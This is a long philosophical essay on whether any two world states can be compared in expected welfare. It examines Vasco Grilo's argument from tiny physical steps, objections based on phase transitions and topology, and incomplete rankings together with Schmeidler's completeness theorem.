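# Whether the expected welfare of any two world states can be compared: tiny differences, incomparability and imprecise value

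## What it means to compare two world states

Ethicists and decision theorists disagree about whether every pair of world states is comparable in welfare. A world state is a way the world might be, such as the world as it is now or the world with a billion fewer chickens. Some hold that, of any two states, either one is better or the two are equally good, however different they are. Others deny this for some pairs. The dispute matters for choice because, on a common view that Ruth Chang describes in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, a person has a justification for choosing one option over another only if it is at least as good. On that view, nobody can justify choosing either of two incomparable options.

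Vasco Grilo (2026) takes a very strong version of the first position in *All pains are comparable?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Grilo holds that one can quantitatively compare any two states of the universe by their "expected total hedonistic welfare".

### Welfare from an impartial standpoint

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the creature living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry distinguishes it from other kinds of value using the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is good but not good *for* the painting. Welfare can be negative, as in a life of unrelieved agony that is worse for the person than no life at all. Hedonists think welfare consists only in the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists think it consists in getting what one wants, and objective list theorists add goods such as friendship or achievement.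 Grilo is a hedonist, which explains the word "hedonistic". The more kinds of goods welfare includes, the less obvious it is that a single amount could sum them up.

Assessing the welfare of a whole state means considering many lives together. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, did so from "the point of view of the Universe", from which no individual's good matters more than anyone else's. *Types of Utilitarianism* distinguishes two assumptions that are often combined here. Impartiality means that a given quantity of well-being has the same value whoever has it. Aggregationism means that the value of an outcome is the sum of the value of the lives in it. Someone can accept the first and reject the second, for instance by denying that any number of mild headaches could outweigh a death. Thomas Nagel, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002), grants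 that everyone's good is equally important from Sidgwick's standpoint but asks whether that standpoint should dominate our practical reasoning. His doubt is about what people should do, so it leaves open how states rank from that standpoint.

### Moments, histories and evidence

"World state" can mean the world at one moment or over its whole history. Grilo's argument starts from momentary states, the condition of every particle in a body and then in the universe. An action changes the history that follows it, and a world that is worse at one moment can have a better history. While a nurse is vaccinating a class of children, the world contains more pain than if she had stayed at home, though the history that follows may contain far less. A pain has an intensity at each moment, but it adds up to an amount of suffering only over time. Philosophers also disagree about whether the value of a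 life is just the sum of its moments. Some think a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that starts well and declines, even if both contain the same total welfare.

The word "expected" brings in probability. To find the expected welfare of a state, multiply the welfare of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results:

EW = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + pₙwₙ

Suppose a vaccination programme would lead to one of three histories, with a total welfare of 100 units (probability 0.5), 300 units (0.3) or −200 units (0.2). Its expected welfare is 50 + 90 − 40 = 100. A second programme would produce 90 units for certain, so its expected welfare is 90. The first is therefore better in expectation, even though it has a one-in-five chance of leading to −200 units.

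Actual and expected welfare can differ greatly. In a case from *Types of Utilitarianism*, a doctor gives a patient with a chronic runny nose a treatment that has a 1% chance of curing her and otherwise kills her. The treatment works, so her actual welfare is higher than it would have been without it, although treating her had much lower expected welfare than not treating her. Expected welfare depends on someone's evidence as well as on the state, so two people with different evidence can assign different expected welfare to the same state without either making a mistake.

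Some of the uncertainty is about how much welfare different animals have, rather than about the future. In the comments under *All pains are comparable?*, Grilo estimates that the total welfare of soil nematodes, which are tiny worms, is between about 0.0025 and 902,000 times that of humans in absolute value, depending on how steeply an animal's welfare rises with its number of neurons. Knowing the exact number of worms would not narrow that range much.

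### Ranked and unranked pairs

Every comparison is made in some respect. Chang remarks that cheese is better than chalk in taste, and it makes no sense to ask which is better in no respect. For world states, the respect is total welfare, actual or expected, from the impartial standpoint.

Once the respect is fixed, the three familiar relations can be defined using only "at least as good as". State A is better than state B if A is at least as good as B and B is not at least as good as A. A is worse than B if B is better than A. The two are equally good if each is at least as good as the other. Philosophers call these positive value relations because they describe how two things relate, unlike "not better than", which describes only how they do not. Two states are comparable if some positive value relation holds between them, and incomparable if none does. Chang argues that there is a fourth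 positive value relation, parity.

*Share the Sugar* (2024) gives an example of the kind of pair that leads people to doubt universal comparability. Patricia could become an artist or a banker. Even from an impersonal point of view, the outcome in which she becomes an artist could be neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the outcome in which she becomes a banker. This differs from a case in which the standard of comparison doesn't apply to the things being compared. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, the number four and the colour blue can't be compared in tastiness, and no theory of value is needed to explain why.

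A preorder is an "at least as good as" ranking that is reflexive and transitive. It is reflexive in that every state is at least as good as itself. It is transitive in that whenever A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, A also ranks at least as high as C. Neither condition requires every pair to be ranked, so a preorder can leave pairs like Patricia's two careers unranked.

Suppose welfare has only two ingredients, pleasure and friendship, and one state is at least as good as another exactly when it has at least as much of both. State A has 8 units of pleasure and 3 of friendship, state B has 3 and 9, and state C has 2 and 2. Then A and B are each better than C, but neither A nor B is at least as good as the other, because A has less friendship and B has less pleasure. This ranking is consistent but incomplete, meaning that it leaves at least one pair unranked. Incompleteness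 doesn't settle whether A and B are incomparable, since on Chang's view an unranked pair may instead be on a par.

One way to complete the ranking is to give each state a single number, because for any two real numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. If a unit of friendship is worth the same as a unit of pleasure, A scores 11, B scores 12 and C scores 4, so B ranks highest. Expected welfare, as defined above, is also a single number, so anyone who accepts that every outcome has one exact welfare and one exact probability has also accepted completeness, at least where the sum is well defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes an exception called the Pasadena game, a gamble whose infinitely many terms add up to different totals in different orders. In their 1944 theory of expected utility, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern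 assumed completeness as an axiom. Much of the dispute is about whether outcomes have exact welfares and probabilities.

### Ranking without a ratio

The three states can also be ranked completely without an exchange rate between pleasure and friendship. We compare friendship first, and use pleasure only to rank states with equal friendship. B is then better than A, and A is better than C, so every pair is ranked, but no amount of extra pleasure would make up for the smallest loss of friendship. Philosophers call such a ranking lexical, after the order of words in a dictionary.

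"Comparable" can mean two things. In the weaker sense, two states are comparable if they can be ranked against each other. In the stronger sense, they must also stand in a definite finite ratio, so that one contains, say, two and a half times as much welfare as the other. Someone who thinks an hour of torture is worse than any number of pinpricks has ranked the two but denies that there is a finite exchange rate between them.

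In *Value Superiority*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz define the matching relation for goods. A is strongly superior to B if any amount of A is better than any amount of B. Such rankings violate the Archimedean axiom. *On Millian Discontinuities* roughly defines the axiom as the claim that, for any two valuable objects, enough of the second is better than the first. A well-known thought experiment tests whether people accept the axiom. A soul waiting to be born can choose either eighty years of fulfilling human life or the life of a barely conscious oyster, with faint pleasures, for as long as it likes. Many people would choose the human life over an oyster life of any length.

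Harms can have exact values even when there is no exchange rate between them. Suppose the first pinprick has a badness of ½ and each further one adds half as much as the one before, so the total never reaches 1. If the torture has a badness of 2, it is exactly four times as bad as the first pinprick, yet no number of pinpricks outweighs it. This cannot happen on a view like Grilo's, where the thousandth pinprick counts for as much as the first.

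Ratios need a zero point as well. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as one at 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68° and 50°. Utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory also have an arbitrary unit and zero, so they support ratios between differences but not between levels. To claim that one state has twice the welfare of another, one must say what zero welfare is. The natural candidate is a condition that is neither good nor bad for the creature in it.

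Grilo uses "comparable" in the stronger sense. When a critic offered magnetism as a property that vanishes at a threshold, he replied that iron's magnetisation above the critical temperature is still comparable with its magnetisation below, because the first is zero times the second. He also writes that he would rather warm slightly cold soil for sufficiently many nematodes than avert a trillion human-years of extreme torture. That preference requires a finite exchange rate between mild discomfort and torture, which a complete ranking alone does not imply.

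Chang calls things incommensurable if no shared unit measures them both, and incomparable only if no positive value relation holds between them. For example, justice and mercy may have no common unit, but justice may still be better than mercy for securing a legitimate state. Other philosophers, including Joseph Raz, use the two words interchangeably.

### Vagueness and the sorites

Grilo argues for his conclusion by linking any two states through a chain of tiny differences, and chains of tiny differences have a bad record in philosophy. The trouble comes from vague words. A word is vague if it has borderline cases, and in the clearest examples, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, no possible inquiry would settle them. "Rich" is vague. Someone with £1 is not rich and someone with £1 billion is, but in between are people whose status stays unclear even after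 an accountant has counted every pound. Now add the pounds one at a time:

1. A person with £1 is not rich.
2. If a person with some number of pounds is not rich, then a person with one pound more is not rich either.
3. Therefore a person with £1 billion is not rich.

Anyone who accepts the first two lines can apply the second 999,999,999 times to reach the third, which is false. This is a sorites argument, named from the Greek for "heap" and usually credited to Eubulides in the fourth century BC. It also works in reverse, taking pounds away from a billionaire until a person with £1 counts as rich. The second line is tempting because "rich" seems to be what Crispin Wright calls tolerant, meaning that a difference of one pound should never decide whether the word applies.

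Most philosophers reject the second line, but they disagree about what is wrong with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) sets out the main proposals. Epistemicists think that some particular pound makes a person rich, but that nobody can know which. Supervaluationists think there are many acceptable ways of making the word "rich" precise. Each of these sets a cutoff, so it is true that there is one, but it is not true of any particular pound that it is the cutoff.

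Any fault in the argument lies in the premise it repeats at each step, not in its form. An argument of the same form that repeats the premise "If this is a whole number of pounds, so is one pound more" never reaches a false conclusion, however many steps it takes.

"Better than" may be vague too. If it is, then for some pairs of states it is neither true nor false that the first is better. Two states are incomparable, by contrast, when it is *false* that the first is better, false that it is worse, and false that the two are equally good.

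### The question and the proposed answers

The question is whether every pair of world states, momentary or historical, is comparable in expected welfare, and if so in which of the two senses. Philosophers and others have given or suggested these answers:

- Every pair stands in a finite ratio, because tiny steps connect any state to any other (Grilo's view).
- Every pair has a ranking, but some bads are worse than any amount of certain others, so that no finite exchange rate links them.
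- Every pair has an exact ranking, and the pairs that seem to lack one are merely pairs we know too little about.
- Some pairs are incomparable, as Raz holds of certain careers.
- Some pairs that are not better, worse or equal are nonetheless comparable, because they are on a par, as Chang holds.
- One of the three ordinary relations holds between any two states, but "better than" is vague and it can be indeterminate which, as John Broome argues.
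- Value itself is imprecise, so that even someone who knew all the facts would find some states only imprecisely equal, as Derek Parfit came to think.
- The actual welfare of any two states may be comparable, but evidence is often too thin to support exact probabilities, and for some pairs that leaves expected welfare incomparable.

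## The argument from tiny steps

In *All pains are comparable?*, published in February 2026, Grilo argues against the view that some pains are incomparably worse than others. Grilo takes the terms for levels of pain from the Welfare Footprint Institute, which measures animal suffering. In the institute's scheme, someone in annoying pain can ignore it most of the time and still enjoy play or company. Excruciating pain is so bad that many people would rather take their own lives than endure it. Grilo's opponents hold that preventing even a moment of excruciating pain is better than preventing any length of annoying pain.

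This view is strong superiority applied to harms. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also define weak superiority, on which *some* amount of one good is better than any amount of another. Applied to pain, the weaker view might be that an hour of excruciating pain is worse than any length of annoying pain, but a tenth of a second of it is not. Grilo rejects both views.

He grants that pains differ in kind, but points out that ice and liquid water also have different properties and we can still compare their temperatures. Similarly, death for someone with fifty years left is a loss of 1.58 billion seconds, even though losing one second of life seems nothing like dying. He suspects that excruciating pain seems incomparably worse than annoying pain only because it is so much more intense.

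### From hot water to the universe

Grilo considers a person holding a hand in hot water for five seconds. He thinks there is no temperature at which making the water 10⁻¹⁰⁰ °C hotter would make the pain incomparably worse, because the two pains would feel practically the same. Since this holds at every temperature, he concludes that the pains at any two temperatures are comparable, even though water at 100 °C would certainly *feel* incomparably worse than water at 50 °C.

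He then turns to the whole human body, described by the state of all its particles. He finds it very counterintuitive that moving one electron by 10⁻¹⁰⁰ m could make two pains incomparable, when much larger physical changes have a negligible effect on experience. All life on Earth descends from a common ancestral population of cells, so he assumes that a huge number of very small changes could lead from any human state to any state of any other organism. In a final sentence, he extends the conclusion to any two states of the universe, and from the intensity of pain to expected total hedonistic welfare.

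In its strongest form, the argument about bodies runs as follows, with "comparable" meaning that two pains stand in a definite ratio:

1. A finite chain of tiny physical changes links any two bodily states, whether human or not.
2. If two states differ by one tiny change, their pains are comparable.
3. If each state in a chain is comparable with the next, the first is comparable with the last.
4. Therefore the pains of any two bodily states are comparable.

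The second line is the neighbour premise. Grilo leaves the third unstated, and whether it is true depends on the sense of "comparable".

Grilo calls the steps "infinitesimal", but the argument needs steps that are tiny and finite. In mathematics, an infinitesimal is smaller than every positive fraction, so no finite number of them adds up to one degree. Steps of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ °C do add up, and 5 × 10¹⁰¹ of them lead from 50 °C to 100 °C. Grilo also suspects that physical quantities vary only in discrete jumps, which he says agrees with quantum mechanics. However, standard quantum mechanics lets a particle's position vary continuously. The argument works whether quantities are continuous or discrete, as long as any jumps are small enough.

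To extend the argument from comparable pains to the comparable expected welfare of whole universes, one must not only lengthen the chain of steps but also put pleasure on the same scale as pain, add up the welfare of separate creatures and give every outcome a probability. Grilo, a committed utilitarian who had already defended complete rankings against Anthony DiGiovanni in the comments under *Maximising expected utility follows from self-evident premises?*, has other reasons for accepting all this. But the electron example gives no reason to accept exact probabilities to someone who doubts that outcomes have them.

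Grilo accepts the argument's implications, including that he would prefer warming enough nematodes to averting torture. Suppose a year of being slightly cold is 10⁻¹⁵ times as bad for a nematode as a year of torture is for a human. Then a trillion human-years of torture are exactly as bad as 10²⁷ nematode-years of slight cold, and preventing 10²⁷ + 1 nematode-years of cold would be better than preventing the torture.

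### Magnets, nerves and knots

Alfredo Parra, whom Grilo had invited to comment because he expected disagreement, objected to the neighbour premise. Parra argued that physical conditions can vary continuously while a property that emerges from them changes abruptly. For example, a heated magnet loses its magnetism entirely at a critical point called the Curie temperature. Some materials lose all electrical resistance when cold enough. A neuron fires fully above a certain voltage and not at all below it.

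His other examples come from topology, the study of the properties of shapes that survive stretching and bending. A rubber sphere stays a topological sphere until someone puts a hole through it, and it can't have a fraction of a hole. A loop of string is either knotted or not. Parra suggested that the morally important feature of an experience might be topological, such as a defect in the brain's electromagnetic field that makes new levels of dissonance possible. If so, moving an electron by 10⁻¹⁰⁰ m would usually change nothing, but at a critical configuration it could change the kind of experience. He thought Grilo's preference about nematodes should count as a *reductio ad absurdum* of the argument.

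Grilo replied that Parra had the magnet wrong, and for iron he was right. Just below the Curie temperature T_C, the magnetisation M that iron has without any external field follows a power law:

M ∝ (T_C − T)^β

According to *Phonon Frequency and its Modification by Magnon-Phonon Coupling* (2023), textbooks give measured values of β of 0.34 ± 0.04 for iron and 0.42 ± 0.07 for nickel. With β = 0.34, bringing iron a thousand times closer to its Curie temperature cuts its magnetisation only about tenfold, and the magnetisation reaches zero without a jump. Grilo's word "smoothly" is still too strong, because when β is less than 1 the curve steepens without limit as it nears T_C, then turns a sharp corner and stays at zero.

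Other magnets behave as Parra described. Rungger and Sanvito write in *Ab initio study on the magneto-structural properties of MnAs* that the magnetic moment of manganese arsenide drops abruptly to zero at 318 K (about 45 °C). White, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tunable Second-Order Structural Transition in As-Deficient MnAs*, measured the jump in crystals slightly short of arsenic. Across one axis of the crystal, the magnetisation at the transition was about 2.35 Bohr magnetons (the usual atomic unit) per manganese ion, compared with 3.6 near absolute zero, so about 65% of the low-temperature magnetisation appears or disappears at once.

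But a jump at one temperature need not be a jump between two neighbouring physical states. Manganese arsenide loses its magnetism at 318 K when heated and regains it only at 307 K when cooled, so at 310 K it may or may not be magnetic, depending on its history. Rungger and Sanvito report that as it crosses the threshold on heating, it absorbs 7,490 joules per kilogram, shrinks by 2.1% and changes its crystal structure. Samples on either side of the threshold therefore differ in much more than temperature. Grilo makes a similar point about boiling water, whose density changes gradually as more of it turns to steam. He gets a detail wrong, though this doesn't affect his point. Density falls as the share of steam grows, and the volume per kilogram, not the density, changes linearly.

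There is also reason to doubt that any real threshold of this kind is perfectly sharp. Butterfield and Bouatta (2011), in *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions*, explain that physicists calculate magnetisation from the free energy. For a system with finitely many particles, the free energy is ordinarily a function without jumps or corners, so a strictly sharp transition requires infinitely many particles. They describe this argument as robust, though not a rigorous theorem. A brain has finitely many particles, so a phase transition in a brain would be very steep but not perfectly sharp. Even if the whole change happened within a billionth of a degree, one of Grilo's steps would cover only 10⁻⁹¹ of that range.

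Neurons also fire in a less clear-cut way than Parra describes. *Generalized reconfigurable memristive dynamical system (MDS) for neuromorphic applications* describes how two standard mathematical models of a neuron respond to a pulse of current. As the pulse gets stronger, the response grows gradually from a small one to a partial spike and then a full spike. The objection hardly applies to nematodes. *Reduced Ca2+ transient amplitudes may signify increased or decreased depolarization* notes that the much-studied nematode *C. elegans* lacks the sodium channels that produce ordinary spikes, and that researchers believe nearly all its neurons communicate through graded signals.

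Parra's topological examples are harder to dismiss, because the number of holes in a surface is a whole number however closely anyone looks. Grilo replied that discontinuous mathematical functions are no evidence about pain. He has a point, since Parra offered a hypothesis about pain but no measurements. But the neighbour premise covers every pair of neighbouring states, so a single exception would make it false. Each thought the other had the burden of proof.

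### Jumps that leave pains comparable

Grilo's more important reply is that his argument doesn't require pain to vary continuously. Even if moving an electron made a pain a million times more intense, the two pains would still be comparable, because their intensities would have a definite ratio. Numbers of holes are comparable for the same reason, since a surface with two holes has twice as many as a surface with one. So most of Parra's examples don't refute the neighbour premise, even if pain does behave like them.

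Confusingly, Grilo does need an axiom that decision theorists call "continuity". Like the Archimedean axiom, it rules out goods that are infinitely more valuable than others. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, which discusses the economist John Harsanyi's assumptions about welfare, distinguishes continuity from completeness. A jump by a factor of a million is compatible with both, but an infinite jump would violate continuity.

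One of Parra's examples comes close to that. In an ordinary loop of wire, an electric current dies away, and it takes longer to do so when the resistance is lower. In an ideal superconductor, which has exactly zero resistance, the current never dies away, so its duration goes from finite to infinite at the threshold. Grilo doesn't discuss superconductors in his reply. His answer about magnets relied on a ratio of zero, and it would not help here because, although zero is a multiple of every number, no other number is a multiple of zero. None of this is evidence that pain has such a threshold.

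The problem with zero also affects the stage about other organisms, because any path through the generations from humans to nematodes includes fertilised eggs, which presumably feel nothing. To keep a definite ratio in both directions at every step, Grilo would need a different route, perhaps one that rearranges a human body into nematodes particle by particle without the pain stopping.

A jump could also leave two pains incomparable if they shared no single scale. In a second comment, Parra wondered whether Grilo was wrong to assume that pain is one-dimensional. Grilo answered that pain has three relevant dimensions (probability, duration and intensity) and that he cares only about their product. He added that the argument works for any number of dimensions, as long as neighbouring states are comparable.

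Neighbouring states may not be comparable, though, if they differ along several dimensions. The previous section's incomplete ranking of pleasure and friendship doesn't rank a state with 8 units of pleasure and 3 of friendship against one with 8.001 and 2.999. The two would still be unranked if they differed by only 10⁻¹⁰⁰ in each dimension. The same could be true of pains if, say, burning and dread were separate dimensions with no exchange rate between them. So Grilo has to show that neighbouring pains share a common scale, as well as that they are extremely similar. Much of his disagreement with his opponents is about whether pains have such a scale.

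### A small doubt at every step

On 7 March Grilo named what he considers the weakest part of the strongest version of his argument, which is that every pair of neighbours must be comparable with certainty. Suppose each pair is comparable only with probability 0.99. He calculates that two pains a thousand steps apart are then comparable with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000432, or about 0.004%.

Multiplying the probabilities like this treats the steps as independent, but doubts about the neighbour premise usually aren't independent from step to step. Someone might give the premise 99% because they see a 1% chance that the true theory of pain makes it fail at every step. That person should be 99% confident in the whole chain, however long it is. If all we know is that each step holds with probability 0.99, the probability that all thousand hold could be anything from 0 to 0.99. The calculation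 also covers only the chance that every step holds, and even if one failed, the pains at the two ends could still be comparable for some other reason.

A more damaging doubt comes from someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that exactly one threshold of incomparability lies between 50 °C and 100 °C, but has no idea where. For them, each of the 5 × 10¹⁰¹ steps has a probability of only 10⁻¹⁰² of containing it. Whichever step Grilo picks, they will be nearly certain that the threshold isn't there, yet still think there is a 50% chance that the chain breaks somewhere. Answers to his question about a single electron therefore can't be used to tell people who believe in a threshold from people who don't.

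### Comparable in principle

In a comment on the post, Jim Buhler was willing to grant Grilo's conclusion. He wrote that one can agree that all pains are comparable in theory and still think torture is so much worse than a pinprick that it will often dominate in practice. He finds this position harder to debunk than the view that small harms never add up to a great one. Nobody knows how many pinpricks outweigh torture, or how intense an animal's experiences can get relative to a human's. Buhler therefore finds it plausible that nematodes, shrimp or even chickens have experiences too mild to dominate the calculation, despite their numbers.

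Grilo agreed with all of this. He estimates that the total welfare of farmed shrimp is between 0.000000282 and 0.282 times that of humans in absolute value, and his range for soil nematodes is even wider. The shrimp range spans a factor of a million because his model has an animal's welfare increase with its number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 1.5. He thinks even these ranges are too narrow because they come from a single type of model, and he admits that he used to be overconfident that effects on the smallest animals dominate. In August 2026, Buhler also suggested in *The Acuity Problem*, an EA Forum post, that we may not be able to infer how intensely a creature can feel from the number of levels of intensity it can experience.

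People who measure animal suffering can work without deciding how many hours of one pain are as bad as an hour of another. Schuck-Paim, Alonso and Hamilton, of the Welfare Footprint team, record the time an animal spends in each of four categories of pain and acknowledge that this doesn't yet give a unified metric of suffering. A farming reform might spare a hen 10 hours of excruciating pain but cause her 1,000 hours of annoying pain. On Grilo's view, the reform reduces her suffering if an hour of excruciating pain is more than 100 times as bad as an hour of annoying pain. Someone could be certain that an exact ratio exists and have no idea whether it is above or below 100.

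## When comparability carries along a chain

Grilo's argument depends on the unstated premise that if each state in a chain is comparable with the next, the first is comparable with the last. Whether this is true depends on what one assumes about small changes, and two such assumptions are easy to confuse.

The neighbour premise is that any two states that differ by a tiny amount are comparable. The preservation premise is that if state A is comparable with state C, then any state that differs from A by a tiny amount is also comparable with C. Grilo's electron example supports at most the neighbour premise, but universal comparability follows only from the preservation premise.

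To see why it follows, take any chain of tiny changes s₀, s₁, …, sₙ and keep comparing each state with s₀:

1. s₀ is comparable with itself, because every state is at least as good as itself.
2. If sₖ is comparable with s₀, then so is sₖ₊₁, because it differs from sₖ only by a tiny change.
3. Therefore sₙ is comparable with s₀.

The chain can be as long as we like, provided it is finite, so its steps can't be true infinitesimals.

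The neighbour premise doesn't support the second line. It implies that s₀ is comparable with s₁, and s₁ with s₂, but not that s₀ is comparable with s₂. To get further, one has to add that comparability is transitive, and there are ordinary reasons to doubt that. Patricia's life as an artist would be better than a life of unrelieved agony, and so would her life as a banker. Both lives are therefore comparable with the life of agony, but that doesn't make them comparable with each other.

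The preservation premise also implies the neighbour premise, because the "third state" can be the original state itself. The reverse does not hold, so someone can consistently find the neighbour premise obvious and reject the preservation premise.

### A hill with two sides

A small example shows that the neighbour premise can be true of a perfectly consistent ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. Let the states be the points on a line, and imagine a hill over the line with its summit at 0. The height at point x is

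f(x) = −|x|

so −3 and 3 are both three units below the summit. Let y be at least as good as x when a walker can get from x to y in steps of length at most 1 without ever going down. Standing still counts as a walk, so the ranking is reflexive. A walk from x to y followed by a walk from y to z is a walk from x to z, so it is also transitive.

Any two points at most 1 apart are comparable, because a single step leads from the lower one to the higher one. But −3 and 3 are incomparable. They are equally high, so a walker who never goes down would have to stay at that height the whole way. No other points have that height, and these two are 6 apart, which is too far for one step.

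−3 is worse than every point between it and 0.5, and worse than 0.5 itself, which a walker can reach by stepping across the summit from −0.5. It is incomparable with every point from there to 3. To cross from the left side to 0.6, for example, a walker would have to start at −0.6 or lower and take a step of at least 1.2, which is too long. So the preservation premise fails at 0.5, because −3 is comparable with 0.5 but not with 0.5 + 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Even if the longest permitted step were 10⁻¹⁰⁰, all points that close together would still be comparable and −3 and 3 would still be incomparable.

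If every step in a chain makes things better, transitivity implies that the last state is better than the first, and the same holds for worse. Each step from −3 to 0 is an improvement, so 0 is better than −3. In Grilo's hot water example, if every rise in temperature makes the pain at least slightly worse, transitivity alone implies that the pain at 100 °C is worse than the pain at 50 °C. But a chain from the present world to one with different animals and different pleasures will usually include both improvements and changes for the worse.

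### Neighbours that differ in two respects

The earlier ranking by pleasure and friendship violates the neighbour premise itself if we treat its unranked pairs as incomparable. For example, (10, 10) and (10 + 10⁻⁶, 10 − 10⁻⁶) are then incomparable.

On a graph with pleasure on one axis and friendship on the other, the states above and to the right of (10, 10) are better than it, and those below and to the left are worse. The states in the other two quarters of the graph are unranked against it. Half of any circle centred on (10, 10) lies in those two quarters, whether its radius is 5 or 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

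This ranking is extreme, because it treats no gain in friendship as enough to make up for the smallest loss of pleasure. A more moderate ranking might hold that a unit of friendship is worth between half a unit and two units of pleasure, with no more exact rate. One state is then at least as good as another if its total is at least as high at every rate in that range. Many trades can now be ranked, but the swap of a millionth of a unit still can't, because it raises the total at a rate of ½ and lowers it at a rate of 2. About a fifth of every circle around (10, 10) remains unranked. Giarlotta and Watson (2020), in *A bi-preference interplay between transitivity and completeness*, describe the general form of such rankings, in which x is at least as good as y when every function in some family gives x at least as high a score.

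A defender of the tiny-steps argument could avoid unranked neighbours by changing one good at a time. They could start from (10, 10), add a millionth of a unit of pleasure, and then remove a millionth of a unit of friendship. The first change makes things better and the second makes them worse, so each state is comparable with the next. But the first and last states are the same incomparable pair as before, so comparability can be lost in only two steps.

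A hedonist like Grilo can reply that welfare has only one ingredient, but then that claim rules out the example, and it would do so even if the steps were large. Adding up welfare impartially doesn't require a single scale. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* allows a person's welfare to be a list of quantities, such as happiness and achievement. It proves a version of Harsanyi's theorem that ranks societies by total expected welfare. These totals can also be lists, so some societies may remain unranked.

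### Schmeidler's theorem

There is a well-known theorem in economics that does derive completeness from assumptions about small changes. Schmeidler (1971), in *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations*, proved it in a two-page note. It uses three ideas from topology:

- A set is open if each of its members has some room around it, so that every point close enough to a member is also in the set. The numbers greater than 2 form an open set.
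- A set is closed if it contains every point that its members come arbitrarily close to. The numbers from 2 upwards, including 2, form a closed set.
- A space is connected if it can't be divided into two non-empty open sets that don't overlap. In a connected space, only the empty set and the whole space are both open and closed.

By Schmeidler's theorem, a preorder on a connected space is complete if it meets three conditions. First, it is non-trivial, meaning that at least one state is better than another. Second, for every state x, the set of states at least as good as x and the set of states at most as good as x are both closed. Third, for every state x, the set of states better than x and the set of states worse than x are both open.

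The short proof below largely follows Giarlotta and Watson, who separate the part about the ranking from the part about the space.

**Step 1.** Suppose x is better than y, and let S be the set of states that are worse than x or better than y. We can show that S contains every state. S is open because it is the union of two open sets. S is also the set of states that are *at most* as good as x or *at least* as good as y, because any state exactly as good as x is better than y, and any state exactly as good as y is worse than x. So S is also the union of two closed sets, which makes it closed. S contains y, so it isn't empty, and in a connected space a nonempty set that is both open and closed must be the whole space.

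**Step 2.** Suppose, for contradiction, that a and b are incomparable. Since the ranking is non-trivial, some state p is better than some state q. By step 1, a is worse than p or better than q. Suppose a is better than q (the other case is the same argument with "better" and "worse" swapped). By step 1 applied to a and q, b is worse than a or better than q. Since a and b are incomparable, b isn't worse than a, so it is better than q. Hence q is worse than both a and b.

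**Step 3.** Let T be the set of states worse than both a and b. T is open. It is also the set of states *at most* as good as both, because if a state were exactly as good as one of them and at most as good as the other, a and b would be comparable. So T is also closed. But T contains q but not a, so it is neither empty nor the whole space. This is impossible in a connected space, so no two states are incomparable.

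The hill ranking violates just one of Schmeidler's conditions. The states better than −3 are those above −3 up to and including 0.5, and this set is not open, because it contains 0.5 but no points just above it. The proof fails at step 1 because the states that are worse than −2 or better than −3 should cover the whole line, but they include nothing above 0.5.

Connectedness is the counterpart of Grilo's chain. In a connected space with a measure of distance, steps of any chosen size link every two points. The converse is false. Steps as small as one likes also link any two fractions, but the fractions aren't connected, because they split into two open sets at √2, which is not a fraction. If physical quantities vary only in jumps, as Grilo suspects, he can't use Schmeidler's theorem. In a space of separate points, every set is both open and closed, so even a very incomplete ranking satisfies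 all the conditions about open and closed sets. Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences*, show that, roughly, connected spaces are the only ones in which such conditions guarantee completeness.

### Whether openness is a technicality

Schmeidler's open and closed conditions are equivalent in a complete ranking, as Gerasimou (2013) notes in *On continuity of incomplete preferences*. If every pair is ranked, the states better than x are all the states that are not at most as good as x, so the set of better states is open exactly when the set of states at most as good as x is closed. This equivalence is one reason the conditions seem harmless. Economists often treat such assumptions as technicalities, and Gorno and Rivello (2020), in *Connected Incomplete Preferences*, call Schmeidler's conditions "seemingly innocuous". In an incomplete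 ranking, however, the states that are not at most as good as x also include those incomparable with x, so one condition can hold without the other, and requiring both is an extra assumption.

The extra claim is close to the preservation premise. If y is better than x, openness guarantees a margin within which any change to y leaves it better than x. But this margin can vary from pair to pair and be arbitrarily small, whereas the preservation premise applies to every tiny change of some fixed size. So openness alone doesn't imply completeness. Suppose that one state is better than another only if it has strictly more of both pleasure and friendship. Every "better" set is then open, but (10, 11) is incomparable with (10, 10), even though (10 + 10⁻⁶, 11) is better than (10, 10). Closedness rules this out, because it makes a state at least as good as x whenever states arbitrarily close to it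 are.

Closedness alone isn't enough either. The original two-goods ranking satisfies it, but although (10, 11) is better than (10, 10), (10 − 10⁻⁶, 11) is not better than (10, 10). Gorno and Rivello give another example, on a square with corners at (0, 0) and (1, 1). Curves of the form (t, t^γ), one for each value of γ, run from the bottom corner to the top one, and two points are comparable only if they lie on the same curve. The "at least as good" sets are closed, one corner is worse than everything else and the other is better than everything else. Yet every point between them is incomparable to some points arbitrarily close to it.

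Khan and Uyanık call a ranking "fragile", Gerasimou's word, if arbitrarily small changes can make some ranked pair incomparable, and "flimsy" if such changes can make some incomparable pair comparable. In a connected space, any non-trivial incomplete preorder that satisfies the closed conditions is fragile, and any that satisfies the open conditions is flimsy. People who believe in incomparability therefore have to accept that somewhere an arbitrarily small change can create or destroy comparability.

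Gerasimou thinks fragility is a serious defect. In a passage that Khan and Uyanık quote, he argues that if marginal changes make two alternatives incomparable, perhaps we should doubt that one was better in the first place. The two-goods case doesn't support this. (10, 11) is better than (10, 10) because it has more friendship and no less pleasure. If we remove a millionth of a unit of pleasure from (10, 11), it no longer has as much pleasure as (10, 10), but that gives us no reason to doubt that it was better before.

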